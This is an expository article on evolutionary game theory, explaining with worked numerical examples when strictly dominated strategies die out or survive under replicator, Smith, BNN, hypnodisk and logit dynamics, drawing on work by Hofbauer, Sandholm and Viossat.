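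Fermi imitation is monotone but not convex monotone. Suppose almost everyone earns 0 and β = 1. A strategy earning 2 then grows at a rate of about tanh(1) = 0.76. An equal mixture of strategies earning 0 and 4.2 has a higher average payoff, 2.1, but the growth rates of those two strategies average only 0.49. Hofbauer and Weibull's guarantee therefore does not cover the Fermi rule, though the rule does eliminate any strategy dominated by another pure strategy.

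### Iterated and weak domination

Once a dominated strategy has almost disappeared, others may become dominated in the game that remains. Suppose three strategies earn F_1 = 0.3 − x_3, F_2 = 0.2 and F_3 = 0, and start with equal shares. Strategy 2 dominates strategy 3. Strategy 1 does not dominate strategy 2, because it earns less when more than 10 per cent of the population plays strategy 3. But x_3 is at most e^(−0.2t), which is below 5 per cent from time 15 onwards. From then on, strategy 1 earns at least 0.05 more than strategy 2, so the log-ratio proof applies to that pair too. Viossat shows that the argument can be repeated for any number of rounds of elimination, for each kind of domination under the matching class of dynamics.

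The proof fails for weak domination, in which a strategy never earns more than another and earns less only at some states. The ratio of the dominated strategy's share to the other's still falls, but the payoff gap may shrink too quickly for the ratio to approach zero. Suppose A always earns 1, B earns 1 + x_C, and C earns nothing. B weakly dominates A, with an advantage only while someone plays C. C is strictly dominated, so it dies out and B's advantage shrinks to zero. From equal shares, the ratio of B to A rises from 1 towards √6 − 1, or about 1.45, and A's share approaches 41 per cent.

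### Discrete time

Biologists often use a version of the replicator equation in which all individuals reproduce at once, in separate generations:

x_i(n+1) = x_i(n) (C + F_i)/(C + F̄)

Each generation, the ratio of strategy i's share to strategy j's is multiplied by (C + F_i)/(C + F_j), where F_i and F_j are their payoffs and C is background fitness, the reproductive success that everyone has regardless of the game. This factor is less than one if j dominates i, so strategies dominated by a single other strategy still go extinct.

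Viossat credits the counterexample for domination by a mixture to Dekel and Scotchmer (1992). In the weather example, suppose wet and dry generations alternate and C is 0. Over two generations, strategies 1 and 2 each multiply by 9 × 1 = 9, and strategy 3 multiplies by 4.5 × 4.5 = 20.25, so the dominated strategy takes over. Discrete time has the same effect as the square root did earlier because the log-ratio now changes by differences in ln(C + F), and the logarithm is concave.

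Raising the background fitness C weakens the effect, because each generation then changes the shares less. Strategy 3 dies out if (C + 9)(C + 1) is greater than (C + 4.5)², which holds when C is above 11.25. Cabrales and Sobel (1992) showed that in any given game, dominated strategies die out if C is large enough. But no single C works for every game. If strategy 3 earned 4.9 instead of 4.5, C would have to be above 75.

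*On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics* (Falniowski and Mertikopoulos, 2024) compares this biological model with two others that have the same continuous-time limit: pairwise proportional imitation in discrete steps, and exponential weights, a learning rule that chooses each strategy with a probability proportional to the exponential of its total past payoff times a step size. In congestion games with two strategies, where a strategy's payoff falls as more people use it, the biological model always converges to equilibrium, while the other two can become chaotic when the steps are large.

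Dominated strategies die out even under chaos of this kind. Under proportional imitation, the ratio of a dominated strategy's share to the dominating strategy's share shrinks at every step, as long as the steps are small enough to keep all shares positive. Under exponential weights, the log of this ratio after any number of rounds is its starting value plus the step size times the sum of the payoff gaps, so the continuous-time proof works at any step size, including for domination by a mixture.

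### Noise

Independent luck averages out in a large population, but a shock that hits everyone using a strategy at once does not. A harsh winter, for example, hits all the squirrels that stored few nuts. The effect of these aggregate shocks depends on where they enter the model.

For imitators whose current payoffs are subject to such shocks, Mertikopoulos and Viossat prove that a strategy i dominated by j goes extinct with probability one if, at every state,

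F_j − F_i > ½ (σ_i² + σ_j²)

where σ_i² is the variance of the shocks to strategy i per unit of time. With a payoff gap of 0.1 and σ = 0.3 for both strategies, the right-hand side is 0.09 and extinction is certain. With σ = 0.4 it is 0.16. A population that starts almost entirely on the dominated strategy will then, with high probability, end up playing nothing else.

Shocks change a rare strategy's share by percentages. A share that rises by 20 per cent and then falls by 20 per cent ends up at 96 per cent of its starting value, so fluctuations tend to make rare strategies rarer, including dominating ones. Noise does not favour bad strategies as such. If all strategies are noisy and earn the same on average, one of them eventually takes over, and each strategy's chance of doing so equals its initial share.

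In the biological model of Fudenberg and Harris, the shocks act on numbers of offspring. Imhof (2005), in *The long-run behavior of the stochastic replicator dynamics*, shows that defection may then die out in the prisoner's dilemma. Apart from random fluctuations, the logarithm of the ratio of defectors to cooperators changes at the rate

F_D − F_C − ½ (σ_D² − σ_C²)

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, defectors earn 1 more than cooperators at every state. If the variance is 3 for defectors and 0.5 for cooperators, defectors' long-run growth rate relative to cooperators is 1 − (3 − 0.5)/2 = −0.25, and defection goes extinct. Equal variances cancel, however large they are, and cooperation goes extinct. Among imitators the variances add instead, so a dominated strategy can survive even when they are equal.

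Mertikopoulos and Viossat find that dominated strategies again die out at every noise level if agents compare total payoffs to date instead of current ones, because the shocks then average out over time.

### Logarithmic payoffs

The exceptions so far change how shares respond to payoffs. *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (Ruiz-Serra, Ay and Harré, 2026) keeps the replicator update and changes the payoffs that go into it. In its model, an agent plans its move against an opponent, with one replicator equation for the agent's intended strategy and another for its prediction of the opponent's. The usual score for strategy i is its expected payoff, Σ_k A_ik y_k, where A_ik is the payoff against the opponent's action k and y_k is the probability of that action. The paper replaces this score with Σ_k A_ik ln y_k.

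Logarithms of probabilities are negative, so a higher payoff now means a lower score. With the earlier prisoner's dilemma payoffs, cooperation scores 2 ln y_C and defection scores 3 ln y_C + ln y_D. Cooperation scores higher by −ln(y_C y_D), which is at least ln 4 (about 1.39). The log-ratio of cooperation to defection therefore rises by at least that much per unit of time, whereas with expected payoffs it falls by 1. Both the agent and its simulated opponent end up cooperating. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that a strategy that strictly dominates all the others always goes extinct under this score.

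This does not always produce cooperation. In the Harmony game, where cooperating is the dominant strategy and is best for both players, both defect under the same score.

The logarithm comes from reading the replicator equation as Bayesian updating. Each strategy becomes a hypothesis about how often the opponent will take each action, and its payoffs are the predicted counts. A strategy with larger payoffs predicts more events, and a longer list of events is less probable. The score leaves out a standard term for the number of orders in which the events could occur, and the reversal can depend on this omission. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, cooperation's smallest lead is 1.91, and the missing term would favour defection by 1.79. Adding 20 to every payoff raises the missing term's advantage for defection to 1.98, which puts defection ahead at some states. Adding a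 constant to every payoff should not matter to the players, so the reversal is less robust than the theorem alone suggests.

The log-ratio proof still applies with the score in place of F_i. The score drives the dynamic, and cooperation has the higher score at every state, so defection is the dominated strategy and dies out, whether or not the score reflects what the players gain. For the strategy that is worse for the players to die out, the protocol must be suitable and the score must rank strategies as the players' real payoffs do.

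### Twins

Twin strategies always earn the same payoff, so F_i − F_j is zero and the ratio of their shares never changes. If twins start with 30 and 10 per cent of the population, their ratio stays at three to one however much their combined share changes. This holds under every monotone dynamic, because equal payoffs give equal per-capita growth rates.

The extinction proof depends on the ratio of two strategies' shares having a proportional growth rate exactly equal to their payoff difference. A feeble twin, which is a copy of a strategy that always earns slightly less, will die out even if it earns only 0.001 less than the original, although the ratio of its share to the original's takes 5,000 time units to fall to 0.7 per cent of its starting value. Such a small disadvantage is enough only because nothing else affects the ratio.

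Suppose something also pulled a strategy and its feeble twin towards equal shares, so that z, the log of the twin's share divided by the better strategy's, changed at the rate −d − 0.05z, where d is the twin's payoff disadvantage. With d = 0.01, z would settle at −0.2, and there would be 0.82 players on the feeble twin for every one on the better strategy. Hofbauer and Sandholm show that such a pull arises if agents who mostly imitate occasionally use another protocol.

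## Why can a dominated strategy survive when agents consider every strategy equally?

Agents who copy random members of the population consider each strategy in proportion to its share. A feeble twin, meaning a copy of another strategy that always earns a little less, then dies out however small its disadvantage. If agents instead draw candidates from a list of all n strategies, each with probability 1/n, the twin can survive indefinitely. The Smith dynamic and the Brown–von Neumann–Nash (BNN) dynamic are the two best-known dynamics that select candidates this way.

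### Two dynamics that draw from a list

The Smith dynamic comes from a 1984 model by M. J. Smith, in which drivers change routes in a road network. A revising agent draws a strategy from the list and switches to it at a rate equal to the gain over the agent's own payoff. If there is no gain, the agent keeps its current strategy.

George Brown and John von Neumann proposed the older BNN dynamic in 1950 for computing optimal strategies in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. John Nash used a discrete-time version in 1951 to prove that equilibria exist. Under BNN, agents draw a candidate strategy from the same list, but they compare its payoff with the population average.

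| | Chance that an i-player considers j | Adoption rate | Mean dynamic for x_i |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise proportional imitation | x_j | [F_j − F_i]_+ | x_i (F_i − F̄) |
| Smith | 1/n | [F_j − F_i]_+ | Σ_j x_j [F_i − F_j]_+ − x_i Σ_j [F_j − F_i]_+ |
| BNN | 1/n | [F_j − F̄]_+ | [F_i − F̄]_+ − x_i Σ_j [F_j − F̄]_+ |

By convention, the equations for Smith and BNN omit the factor 1/n, which changes only the speed of the dynamics. Smith and pairwise proportional imitation have the same adoption rule, so if a dominated strategy survives under one and dies out under the other, the difference must come from the selection step.

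BNN also changes the adoption rule. Agents compare a strategy's payoff with the population average instead of their own payoff, so they sometimes switch to a strategy with a lower payoff. In the earlier example, the shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the payoffs are 1, 2 and 3, and the average is 1.5. Some agents who earn 3 still move to strategy 2, because 2 is more than 1.5. The three shares change at rates of −1.2, −0.1 and +1.3, so strategy 2 loses players even though it earns more than average.

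*Irrational Behavior in the Brown–von Neumann–Nash Dynamics* (Berger and Hofbauer, 2004) interprets the dynamic as one in which randomly chosen players leave the game and newcomers replace them. The newcomers adopt only strategies that earn more than average, and favour those that earn the most. Comparing with the average is less strange here because a newcomer has no current payoff to compare with. For agents who stay in the game and revise, Hofbauer and Sandholm find the Smith protocol more realistic, since it uses the agent's own payoff instead of the average.

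### Twins end up with equal shares

Under the replicator equation, the ratio between two twins' shares never changes. Under the Smith and BNN dynamics, the shares move towards each other. Agents playing other strategies are equally likely to draw either twin and adopt both at the same rate, so the twins gain the same number of players. But each twin loses players in proportion to how many it has, so the more common twin loses more.

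Suppose 30 per cent of the population plays one twin and 10 per cent plays the other. Each gains 0.02 of the population per unit of time, and players leave both at a rate of 0.1. The common twin's share changes by 0.02 − 0.03 = −0.01 and the rare twin's by 0.02 − 0.01 = +0.01. Relative to its size, the common twin shrinks by about 3 per cent, while the rare one grows by 10 per cent. Under fair selection, the common twin would instead receive 0.03 of the total inflow of 0.04.

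In general, if S and T are twins,

d/dt (x_S − x_T) = −(x_S − x_T) Σ_j ρ_Sj

The sum is the rate at which an S-player switches to other strategies. If this rate is constant at 0.1, the gap between the twins halves about every seven units of time. At a Nash equilibrium nobody switches, so the gap stays constant.

Berger and Hofbauer liken considering every strategy equally to the principle of insufficient reason, which assigns equal probabilities to options when there is no reason to prefer one. They find this perfectly reasonable for twin strategies, but show that it is incompatible with eliminating dominated strategies.

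Mertikopoulos and Viossat describe the underlying effect as an advantage to rarity. When agents draw strategies from a list, a rare strategy has a large selection multiplier, so it can grow faster per head than a common one with a slightly higher payoff. This cannot happen under fair selection with a monotone adoption rule.

### Why the population must keep moving

The advantage of being rare is not enough for a dominated strategy to survive. The only rest points of the Smith and BNN dynamics are Nash equilibria, so a dominated strategy can survive only while the population shares keep changing.

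Suppose the shares have stopped changing under the Smith dynamic, and consider the strategy with the highest payoff. Nobody leaves it, so nobody can be joining it. But anyone earning less would draw it with probability 1/n and switch to it at a positive rate. So nobody earns less, and the state is a Nash equilibrium. The argument fails for pairwise proportional imitation, as the earlier example of universal cooperation showed.

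Suppose a state under BNN is not a Nash equilibrium. Some strategy then earns more than the average, so agents leave every strategy that earns the average or less. These include the strategy in use with the lowest payoff. No agents switch to it, so its share falls and the state is not a rest point.

In games where the population converges, the advantage that equal sampling gives rare strategies can speed up the extinction of a dominated strategy, because the better strategy may be the rare one. Suppose 99 per cent of the population cooperates in the earlier prisoner's dilemma. Under pairwise proportional imitation, cooperators rarely meet a defector at first, and cooperation takes 4.6 units of time to fall to one half. Under the Smith dynamic, with its factor of 1/2 restored, each cooperator draws defection half the time, and cooperation falls to one half in 1.4 units.

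Smith and BNN also converge in every potential game, where a single function of the state rises whenever agents switch to strategies with higher payoffs. The standard commuting game belongs to this class, as Sandholm explains, so a route that is always slower than another ends up with no drivers. To show that a dominated strategy can survive, Hofbauer and Sandholm need a game in which the population never settles.

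### Bad Rock-Paper-Scissors

In bad Rock-Paper-Scissors, a loss lowers a player's payoff by more than a win raises it, whereas in the standard game the two amounts are equal. Suppose the payoff is 1 for a win, −2 for a loss and 0 for a draw. The only Nash equilibrium has a third of the population playing each strategy, which gives everyone an average payoff of −1/3. If everyone played the same strategy, they would all get 0.

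The equilibrium is unstable. Suppose a small share ε of the population moves from paper to rock. Rock players now lose less often to paper, so their average payoff rises by 2ε. Paper players win more often, but their payoff rises by only ε. Rock has gained players and also gained more payoff than paper, so the shift away from equal shares reinforces itself. If a win added 2 and a loss subtracted 1, rock would gain ε and paper 2ε, and the shift would tend to reverse.

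The general formula is short. If the shares change by small amounts z_i that sum to zero, and the payoffs change by ΔF_i as a result, then

Σ_i z_i ΔF_i = ½ (cost of a loss − gain from a win) Σ_i z_i²

This quantity is positive exactly when the game is bad. Berger and Hofbauer use it to show that half the sum of the squared positive excess payoffs grows along every path of the BNN dynamic near the equilibrium, where that function is smallest. Hofbauer and Sandholm extend the result to the Smith dynamic using a similar function.

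The equilibrium is the only rest point, so the population cannot settle anywhere else. With three strategies, the state moves on a flat triangle. By the Poincaré–Bendixson theorem, a path on such a surface that stays in a bounded region without rest points must approach a closed loop. The population therefore cycles forever under both dynamics. When rock is common, paper has the highest payoff and spreads, followed by scissors and then rock again.

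Persistent cycles also arise outside artificial games. Sandholm gives the example of markets where sellers charge different prices for the same product. Several models predict that equilibria with these price differences are unstable, but that the differences can persist through cycles. Sandholm considers these predictions consistent with evidence from real markets and experiments.

### The feeble twin

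Berger and Hofbauer devised the construction for BNN, and Hofbauer and Sandholm's first theorem extends it to the Smith dynamic and many related protocols. The first step is to add to Rock-Paper-Scissors a strategy, Twin, that earns the same as Scissors and affects the other players in the same way. The game then has a line of Nash equilibria in which Rock and Paper each have a third of the population, and Scissors and Twin divide the remaining third in any proportion.

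This line repels the population just as the single equilibrium did, so from any starting point off the line the shares keep moving. Some agents are always leaving some strategy, and the gap between Scissors and Twin closes. The population ends up cycling among states where the two have equal shares. These cycles go around the equilibrium in which Scissors and Twin have a sixth each, so at some point in every cycle the two together exceed a third of the population, and Twin alone exceeds a sixth.

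Next, suppose we subtract a small penalty d from Twin's payoff at every state, so that Scissors strictly dominates Twin. The equations change continuously with the payoffs, so a general theorem about differential equations implies that, for small enough d, there is still a set of states that attracts the population, close to the old one. The population also keeps circling the line of equilibria, because its speed around the old cycle never dropped to zero. Twin's share therefore stays above some positive level forever and repeatedly exceeds one sixth, from every starting point outside a thin tube around that line.

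For BNN, a rough calculation shows why a small penalty does so little. Let K be the sum of all positive excess payoffs, which is the rate at which the gap between twins closes. The penalty widens the gap between Scissors and Twin by at most d per unit of time, so

d/dt (x_S − x_T) ≤ d − K (x_S − x_T)

Away from equilibrium, K stays above some positive minimum. If that minimum is 0.5 and d is 0.01, Twin ends up no more than two percentage points behind Scissors.

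The adoption rate in the theorem can be any sufficiently smooth function of the gain, measured against either the agent's own payoff or the average, that is zero for losses, positive for gains and has a positive slope where gains begin. Hofbauer and Sandholm can also raise the figure of one sixth for the dominated strategy's share to any number below one half. They do this by choosing unequal payoffs for Rock, Paper and Scissors, so that almost the whole population plays Scissors or Twin at the equilibria the cycle surrounds. Their second theorem covers any dynamic that meets four general conditions, but it requires a specially designed game and gives no such figure for the dominated strategy's share.

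### How large the disadvantage can be

The theorem guarantees that Twin survives if d is small enough, but it doesn't specify how small. Hofbauer and Sandholm therefore computed the cycles numerically for the game with payoffs of 0, −2 and 1. The table gives the largest penalty at which Twin still reaches a given share at some point in every cycle.

| Share that Twin keeps reaching | Largest d under BNN | Largest d under Smith |
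|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| 5 per cent | 0.19 | 0.47 |
| 1 per cent | 0.22 | 0.66 |

These penalties are large for a game in which a win is worth 1. Under the Smith dynamic, one agent in twenty repeatedly plays a strategy whose payoff is always 0.47 lower than that of an available alternative. Under BNN, Twin's share falls roughly linearly as d rises and is nearly zero by d = 0.22. Under Smith, it falls much more gradually.

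Hofbauer and Sandholm attribute the difference between the BNN and Smith dynamics to the benchmark agents use to judge a candidate strategy. Under BNN, the candidate's payoff must exceed the population average. Agents under Smith compare it with their own current payoff instead, so an agent who is doing badly can switch to a strategy that is itself below average.

If d is 0.5 and 20 per cent of the population plays Rock, 50 Paper, 20 Scissors and 10 Twin, then Rock earns −0.7, Paper −0.4, Scissors 0.1 and Twin −0.4, and the average is −0.36. Twin earns less than average, so under BNN nobody adopts it and its share falls at a rate of 0.046. Under Smith, Rock players gain 0.3 by switching to Twin, so they switch to it at a rate of 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. Twin players switch to Scissors at a rate of 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. Twin's share therefore rises at a rate of 0.01, even though it earns less than average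 and 0.5 less than Scissors.

The equations show that this is no accident of the numbers. The BNN inflow to strategy i is [F_i − F̄]_+, which can also be written as

[Σ_j x_j (F_i − F_j)]_+

The Smith inflow to strategy i is Σ_j x_j [F_i − F_j]_+. Agents who would lose by switching to i count as zero in this formula, whereas in the BNN formula they offset those who would gain. The Smith inflow is therefore never smaller than the BNN inflow. The two are equal for the best-paid strategy, because nobody would lose by switching to it. For any other strategy, the Smith inflow is larger whenever some agents earn less than that strategy and others earn more.

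A dominated strategy also needs only an occasional payoff advantage to survive, because its outflow shrinks in proportion as it becomes rarer, but its inflow does not. Under BNN, Twin persists if its payoff exceeds the average at some point in every cycle. Under Smith, it persists if its payoff sometimes exceeds the lowest payoff among strategies in use. Scissors always leads the lowest payoff by at least as much as it leads the average, so Twin can survive a larger penalty under Smith.

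How large a penalty Twin can survive also depends on the game. In Berger and Hofbauer's version, a loss gives −3 and a win still gives 1, and under BNN Twin disappears only when its penalty reaches about 0.47. Half the difference between the size of a loss and the size of a win is 1 in that game and 0.5 in Hofbauer and Sandholm's, so the push away from equilibrium is twice as strong. This probably makes the cycles wider and raises Twin's payoff during the favorable parts of each cycle.

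### Longer lists of strategies

When agents draw strategies uniformly from a list, the outcome depends on how the list divides up the options. Adding Twin raises the chance that an agent considers some form of Scissors from one third to one half. The equation for the gap between twins holds for any number of them. If there were nine feeble twins instead of one, their penalties were tiny and the population kept cycling, Scissors and its twins would have nearly equal shares, so about nine tenths of the agents playing any of these ten strategies would be playing a dominated one.

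In many applications the list of strategies has no natural length. For example, a seller can set any price within a range, but a computer simulation has to replace the range with a grid of n prices. In *Choice Paralysis in Evolutionary Games*, Anderson (2025) examines whether such a grid gives the right answer under the replicator equation, BNN, and pairwise comparison dynamics, which include the Smith dynamic. Anderson keeps the factor 1/n, which matters here because agents with more options would otherwise revise more often.

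Over any fixed period, the population's path on the grid approaches its path with infinitely many strategies as the grid becomes finer. This mainly requires that similar strategies earn similar payoffs and that payoffs respond smoothly to the population's behaviour. Anderson shows that the result holds for all three dynamics under these conditions, provided the adoption rates of the pairwise comparison dynamics are smooth enough, as they are in the Smith dynamic.

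The grids can give the wrong outcome in the long run. Anderson uses the term "choice paralysis" for cases in which the population converges on every grid, but no single speed of convergence holds for all grids. This happens when switching rates fall towards zero as the number of strategies grows. Without this slowdown, the grids also give the right long-run outcome.

In Anderson's example, each strategy earns minus its own share, so agents do best by avoiding one another. Under the replicator equation, the population converges to equal shares on every finite grid of strategies. But with infinitely many strategies and a smoothly spread population, no strategy has a positive share, so everyone earns 0 and the population never changes.

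Anderson works out this example only for the replicator equation, but the same slowdown occurs under the Smith dynamic. Suppose there are ten strategies, five with 15 per cent of the population each and five with 5 per cent each, and the rare strategies have a payoff 0.1 higher than the common ones. Three quarters of the agents play a common strategy, and they draw a rare one half the time, so agents move to rare strategies at a rate of 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.0375. With a thousand strategies divided in the same way, the payoff gap is 0.001 and the rate is 0.000375, a hundred times slower. Agents who draw from a list are sure to notice rare strategies, but they switch slowly when the gain is small.

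Anderson does not consider dominated strategies, and the long-run theorem applies only to populations that converge. A feeble twin survives only in a population that keeps moving, so the theorem about fixed periods applies to such games instead. A fine enough grid will reproduce the cycles accurately over any finite period, but the theorem does not guarantee that they continue forever with infinitely many strategies.

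## How general is survival when agents can discover unused strategies?

The survival results for the Smith and BNN dynamics rely on the exact formulas of those dynamics, and in practice nobody knows exactly how people revise their choices. Hofbauer and Sandholm therefore prove a second theorem that covers every dynamic, whatever its formula, that satisfies four conditions: continuity, positive correlation, Nash stationarity and innovation. For each such dynamic there is a game in which a strictly dominated strategy survives from most starting points. The exceptions lie in a set whose size can be fixed in advance, however small.

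### The four conditions

Let V_i(x) stand for dx_i/dt, the rate at which strategy i's share changes at state x.

Continuity requires that the change in V be at most some constant times the change in payoffs and shares. This excludes the best response dynamic, introduced by Gilboa and Matsui in 1991, in which every revising agent switches to whichever strategy currently earns the most, however small its lead. Hofbauer and Sandholm consider continuity natural because only agents with extremely accurate information could follow a rule that depends on such tiny differences.

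Positive correlation requires that

Σ_i V_i(x) F_i(x) > 0 whenever V(x) ≠ 0

The sum is the rate at which the average payoff would rise if every strategy's payoff stayed fixed while agents switched. In the earlier example with shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and payoffs of 1, 2 and 3, it is 0.45 under the replicator equation and 2.5 under BNN. The condition is weak, since the sum is positive under BNN even though strategy 2 earns more than average and loses players. But it does exclude rules under which agents switch at random. If 90 per cent of agents play A, 10 per cent play B, and both strategies earn 1, random switching moves the shares towards one half while the sum is zero rather than positive. Without this condition, a dominated strategy could survive because agents kept switching to it by mistake.

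Nash stationarity requires that V(x) = 0 only at Nash equilibria. The replicator equation violates this condition because it is at rest when everyone cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma. Positive correlation implies the converse, that V(x) = 0 at every Nash equilibrium, because no possible change in the shares makes the sum above positive there.

Innovation requires that if a state x is not a Nash equilibrium and some unused strategy i earns at least as much as every other strategy, then V_i(x) > 0, so some agents discover i. This again excludes the replicator equation and every other rule based purely on imitation.

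*Finite composite games* (2015) proves that the replicator, BNN, Smith and best response dynamics all satisfy positive correlation. Of these, only the replicator equation violates Nash stationarity, and only at states where some strategy is unused. According to *Evolutionary dynamics in heterogeneous populations* (2018), smooth versions of the best response dynamic are the exception among the major dynamics because they violate both conditions.

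### The hypnodisk game

The proof requires a single game in which the population keeps moving under every dynamic that satisfies the conditions. Hofbauer and Sandholm construct such a game with three strategies, which they call the hypnodisk game, because the equilibrium of bad Rock-Paper-Scissors attracts the population under some dynamics.

The population states of a three-strategy game form a triangle with equal shares at its centre. A state's distance from the centre is the square root of Σ_i (x_i − 1/3)². Two circles around the centre have radii r and R, with r < R, and R must be below 1/√6 (about 0.41) so that the larger circle fits inside the triangle.

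Inside the small circle, each strategy's payoff equals its share, F_i = x_i. This is a coordination game, so agents do best by choosing the most common strategy. Positive correlation then requires Σ_i V_i x_i > 0, which means the sum of the squared shares must rise. That sum equals the squared distance from the centre plus 1/3, so the population moves away from the centre under any dynamic that satisfies positive correlation, unless it starts there.

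Outside the large circle, F_i = 2/3 − x_i. Agents do best by choosing the least common strategy, and the same calculation with the sign reversed shows that the population moves inwards.

Between the circles, the payoffs change gradually from one pattern to the other. An angle θ rises in proportion to the distance from the centre, from 0 at the small circle to 180 degrees at the large one, and

F_i = 1/3 + cos θ (x_i − 1/3) + (sin θ/√3)(x_{i+1} − x_{i+2})

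where the strategy numbers wrap round, so that strategy 1 follows strategy 3. The table gives payoffs for r = 0.1 and R = 0.3 at three states in which strategy 1 is the most common.

| Distance from the centre | Shares of strategies 1, 2 and 3 | Payoffs | Best strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 (inside the small circle) | 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | 1 |
| 0.20 (halfway between the circles) | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.33, 0.19, 0.47 | 3 |
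| 0.35 (outside the large circle) | 0.62, 0.19, 0.19 | 0.05, 0.48, 0.48 | 2 and 3 |

Halfway between the circles, strategy 3 is best when strategy 1 is common, strategy 2 is best when 3 is common, and strategy 1 is best when 2 is common, as in Rock-Paper-Scissors.

Once the population is in the ring between the circles, it cannot leave. Agents use all three strategies there, but the three payoffs are never all equal, so the ring contains no Nash equilibrium and, by Nash stationarity, no rest point. The Poincaré–Bendixson theorem therefore implies that the population approaches a closed loop inside the ring and circulates forever.

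### The twin and the penalty

The next step adds a twin of strategy 3, as the earlier construction did for Scissors. The equilibrium at the centre again becomes a line of equilibria, the circles become cylinders around this line, and the population ends up circulating between the cylinders.

So far nothing prevents the twin's share from falling to zero. Under the Smith and BNN dynamics, the shares of twins move towards each other, but the four conditions do not imply this, since agents might be biased against the twin. Hofbauer and Sandholm argue by contradiction, supposing that the set of states the population approaches in the long run includes one at which nobody plays the twin.

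If nobody plays the twin now, nobody played it at any earlier time. An unused strategy has no outflow, so by continuity the outflow from a rare one is at most a constant times its share. The share can therefore shrink exponentially but cannot reach zero in finite time.

The population's past states then all belong to the original three-strategy hypnodisk game and lie inside the ring. Traced backwards, the path approaches a closed loop around the ring. Each of the three strategies is best in a stretch of the ring reaching from the inner circle to the outer one, so the loop must pass through the stretch where strategy 3 is best. The twin is equally good there, and innovation requires some agents to adopt it. This contradicts the assumption that nobody plays the twin on the loop.

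The long-run set therefore stays a positive distance from all states without the twin. The last step is to impose a small penalty d on the twin, as with Smith and BNN. By continuity, a nearby long-run set still exists, and the twin keeps a positive share on it. The same argument shows that the twin still survives if the equation itself is slightly perturbed.

The theorem does not quantify the surviving share, which could be tiny if agents strongly avoid the twin without excluding it. If the dynamic treats all strategies alike, the shares of strategy 3 and the twin become nearly equal, and the twin's share again exceeds 1/6 infinitely often. Mertikopoulos and Viossat add that with equal shares, the twin's share never falls much below 1/6 − R/√6, which is 12.6 per cent for R = 0.1.

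The theorem also doesn't establish how large the penalty d can be. The thresholds in the earlier table for the BNN and Smith dynamics came from numerical calculations for one game, and under another dynamic the penalized strategy might survive only if d is tiny.

### A little direct choice among imitators

Pure imitation is outside the theorem, but mixtures of imitation and direct choice are not. Hofbauer and Sandholm combine nine tenths of pairwise proportional imitation with one tenth of the Smith protocol:

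ρ_ij = 0.9 x_j [F_j − F_i]_+ + 0.1 [F_j − F_i]_+

In a simulation of bad Rock-Paper-Scissors with payoffs of 1 for a win, −1.1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, adding a duplicate of Scissors, called Twin, makes the population converge to a cycle in which Scissors and Twin have equal shares. Under the replicator equation alone, the ratio of the two would stay at its starting value. With a small penalty on Twin, the cycle shifts slightly towards Scissors, and Twin survives.

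For example, suppose the shares of Rock, Paper, Scissors and Twin are 0.2, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, and Twin has no penalty yet. Scissors and Twin both earn 0.28, while Rock earns −0.25 and Paper −0.13. Imitation raises the shares of Scissors and Twin at the same per-capita rate, 0.28. The Smith part adds 0.031 of the population per unit of time to each, which is a per-capita rate of 0.16 for Scissors and 0.31 for Twin. Twin therefore grows faster per capita, and would still do so at this state with any penalty below about 0.09.

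Direct choice plays a larger role here than "one tenth" suggests, because the Smith formula omits the factor 1/n. With four strategies, the list accounts for 0.4 of every 1.3 candidates that agents consider, or 31 per cent. But the theorem applies at much smaller weights, since any positive weight on the Smith protocol makes the mixture satisfy all four conditions. The Smith part moves agents at every state that is not a Nash equilibrium and brings players to unused best strategies, while the imitative part never makes the correlation negative. Dominated strategies are therefore certain to die out in every game only if the weight is exactly zero. Even a weight of one per cent lets them survive in some games, although a smaller weight would presumably allow only a smaller penalty.

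### Best responses with and without noise

Under the best response dynamic, no agent switches to a dominated strategy, because it is never the best one. At a rate of one revision per agent per unit of time, the strategy's share falls as e^(−t), to 0.7 per cent of its starting value after five units. Viossat notes that the result extends to repeated rounds of eliminating dominated strategies.

Under this dynamic, a tiny payoff difference can change which strategies survive. In bad Rock-Paper-Scissors with a feeble twin, any positive penalty on Twin leads to a cycle among Rock, Paper and Scissors, with Twin unused. If Twin instead earns slightly more than Scissors, the cycle runs through Twin, and Scissors disappears. In either case, a difference of 0.000001 has the same long-run effect as a difference of 0.1.

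The logit dynamic replaces the exact best response with a noisy one:

dx_i/dt = L_i − x_i, where L_i = exp(F_i/η) / Σ_k exp(F_k/η)

A revising agent chooses strategy i with probability L_i. Agents perceive payoffs with random errors whose standard deviation is about 1.28η, where η is the noise level. As η tends to zero, agents almost always choose the best strategy.

Under the formula, agents choose Twin e^(−d/η) times as often as Scissors at every state, because Twin always earns d less. The ratio of Twin's share to Scissors' share therefore tends to e^(−d/η), whatever the rest of the population does.

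| Noise level η | Twin players per 100 Scissors players, d = 0.05 | Twin players per 100 Scissors players, d = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.7 | almost none |
| 0.05 | 37 | 2 |
| 0.10 | 61 | 14 |
| 0.20 | 78 | 37 |

Hofbauer and Sandholm computed the cycles at these four noise levels in the game with payoffs of 0, −2 and 1. When the noise level η and the penalty d are both close to zero, Twin repeatedly approaches 2/7 of the population, or 29 per cent, because Scissors alone peaks at 4/7 in the best response cycle and Twin takes nearly half of that. Twin's share drops quickly as d rises if there is little noise. More noise lowers its peak at small penalties but lets it keep a substantial share at much larger ones.

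The logit dynamic violates positive correlation, so the theorem does not cover this example. The example is also weaker evidence that ordinary learning protects dominated strategies, because errors alone keep Twin in use. In a prisoner's dilemma in which defection always earns 0.2 more, a logit population with η = 0.2 settles with 27 per cent of agents cooperating, without any cycling. But the cycle makes Scissors, and Twin with it, very common at times, even when the noise is so small that a strategy earning far less than the best one would have almost no players.

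### Would agents not simply avoid a dominated strategy?

One could object that these results discredit the models, since a person who notices that a strategy is dominated will stop playing it. Hofbauer and Sandholm reply that agents may not notice this in a large, complicated game, which is where people are likely to rely on rules of thumb.

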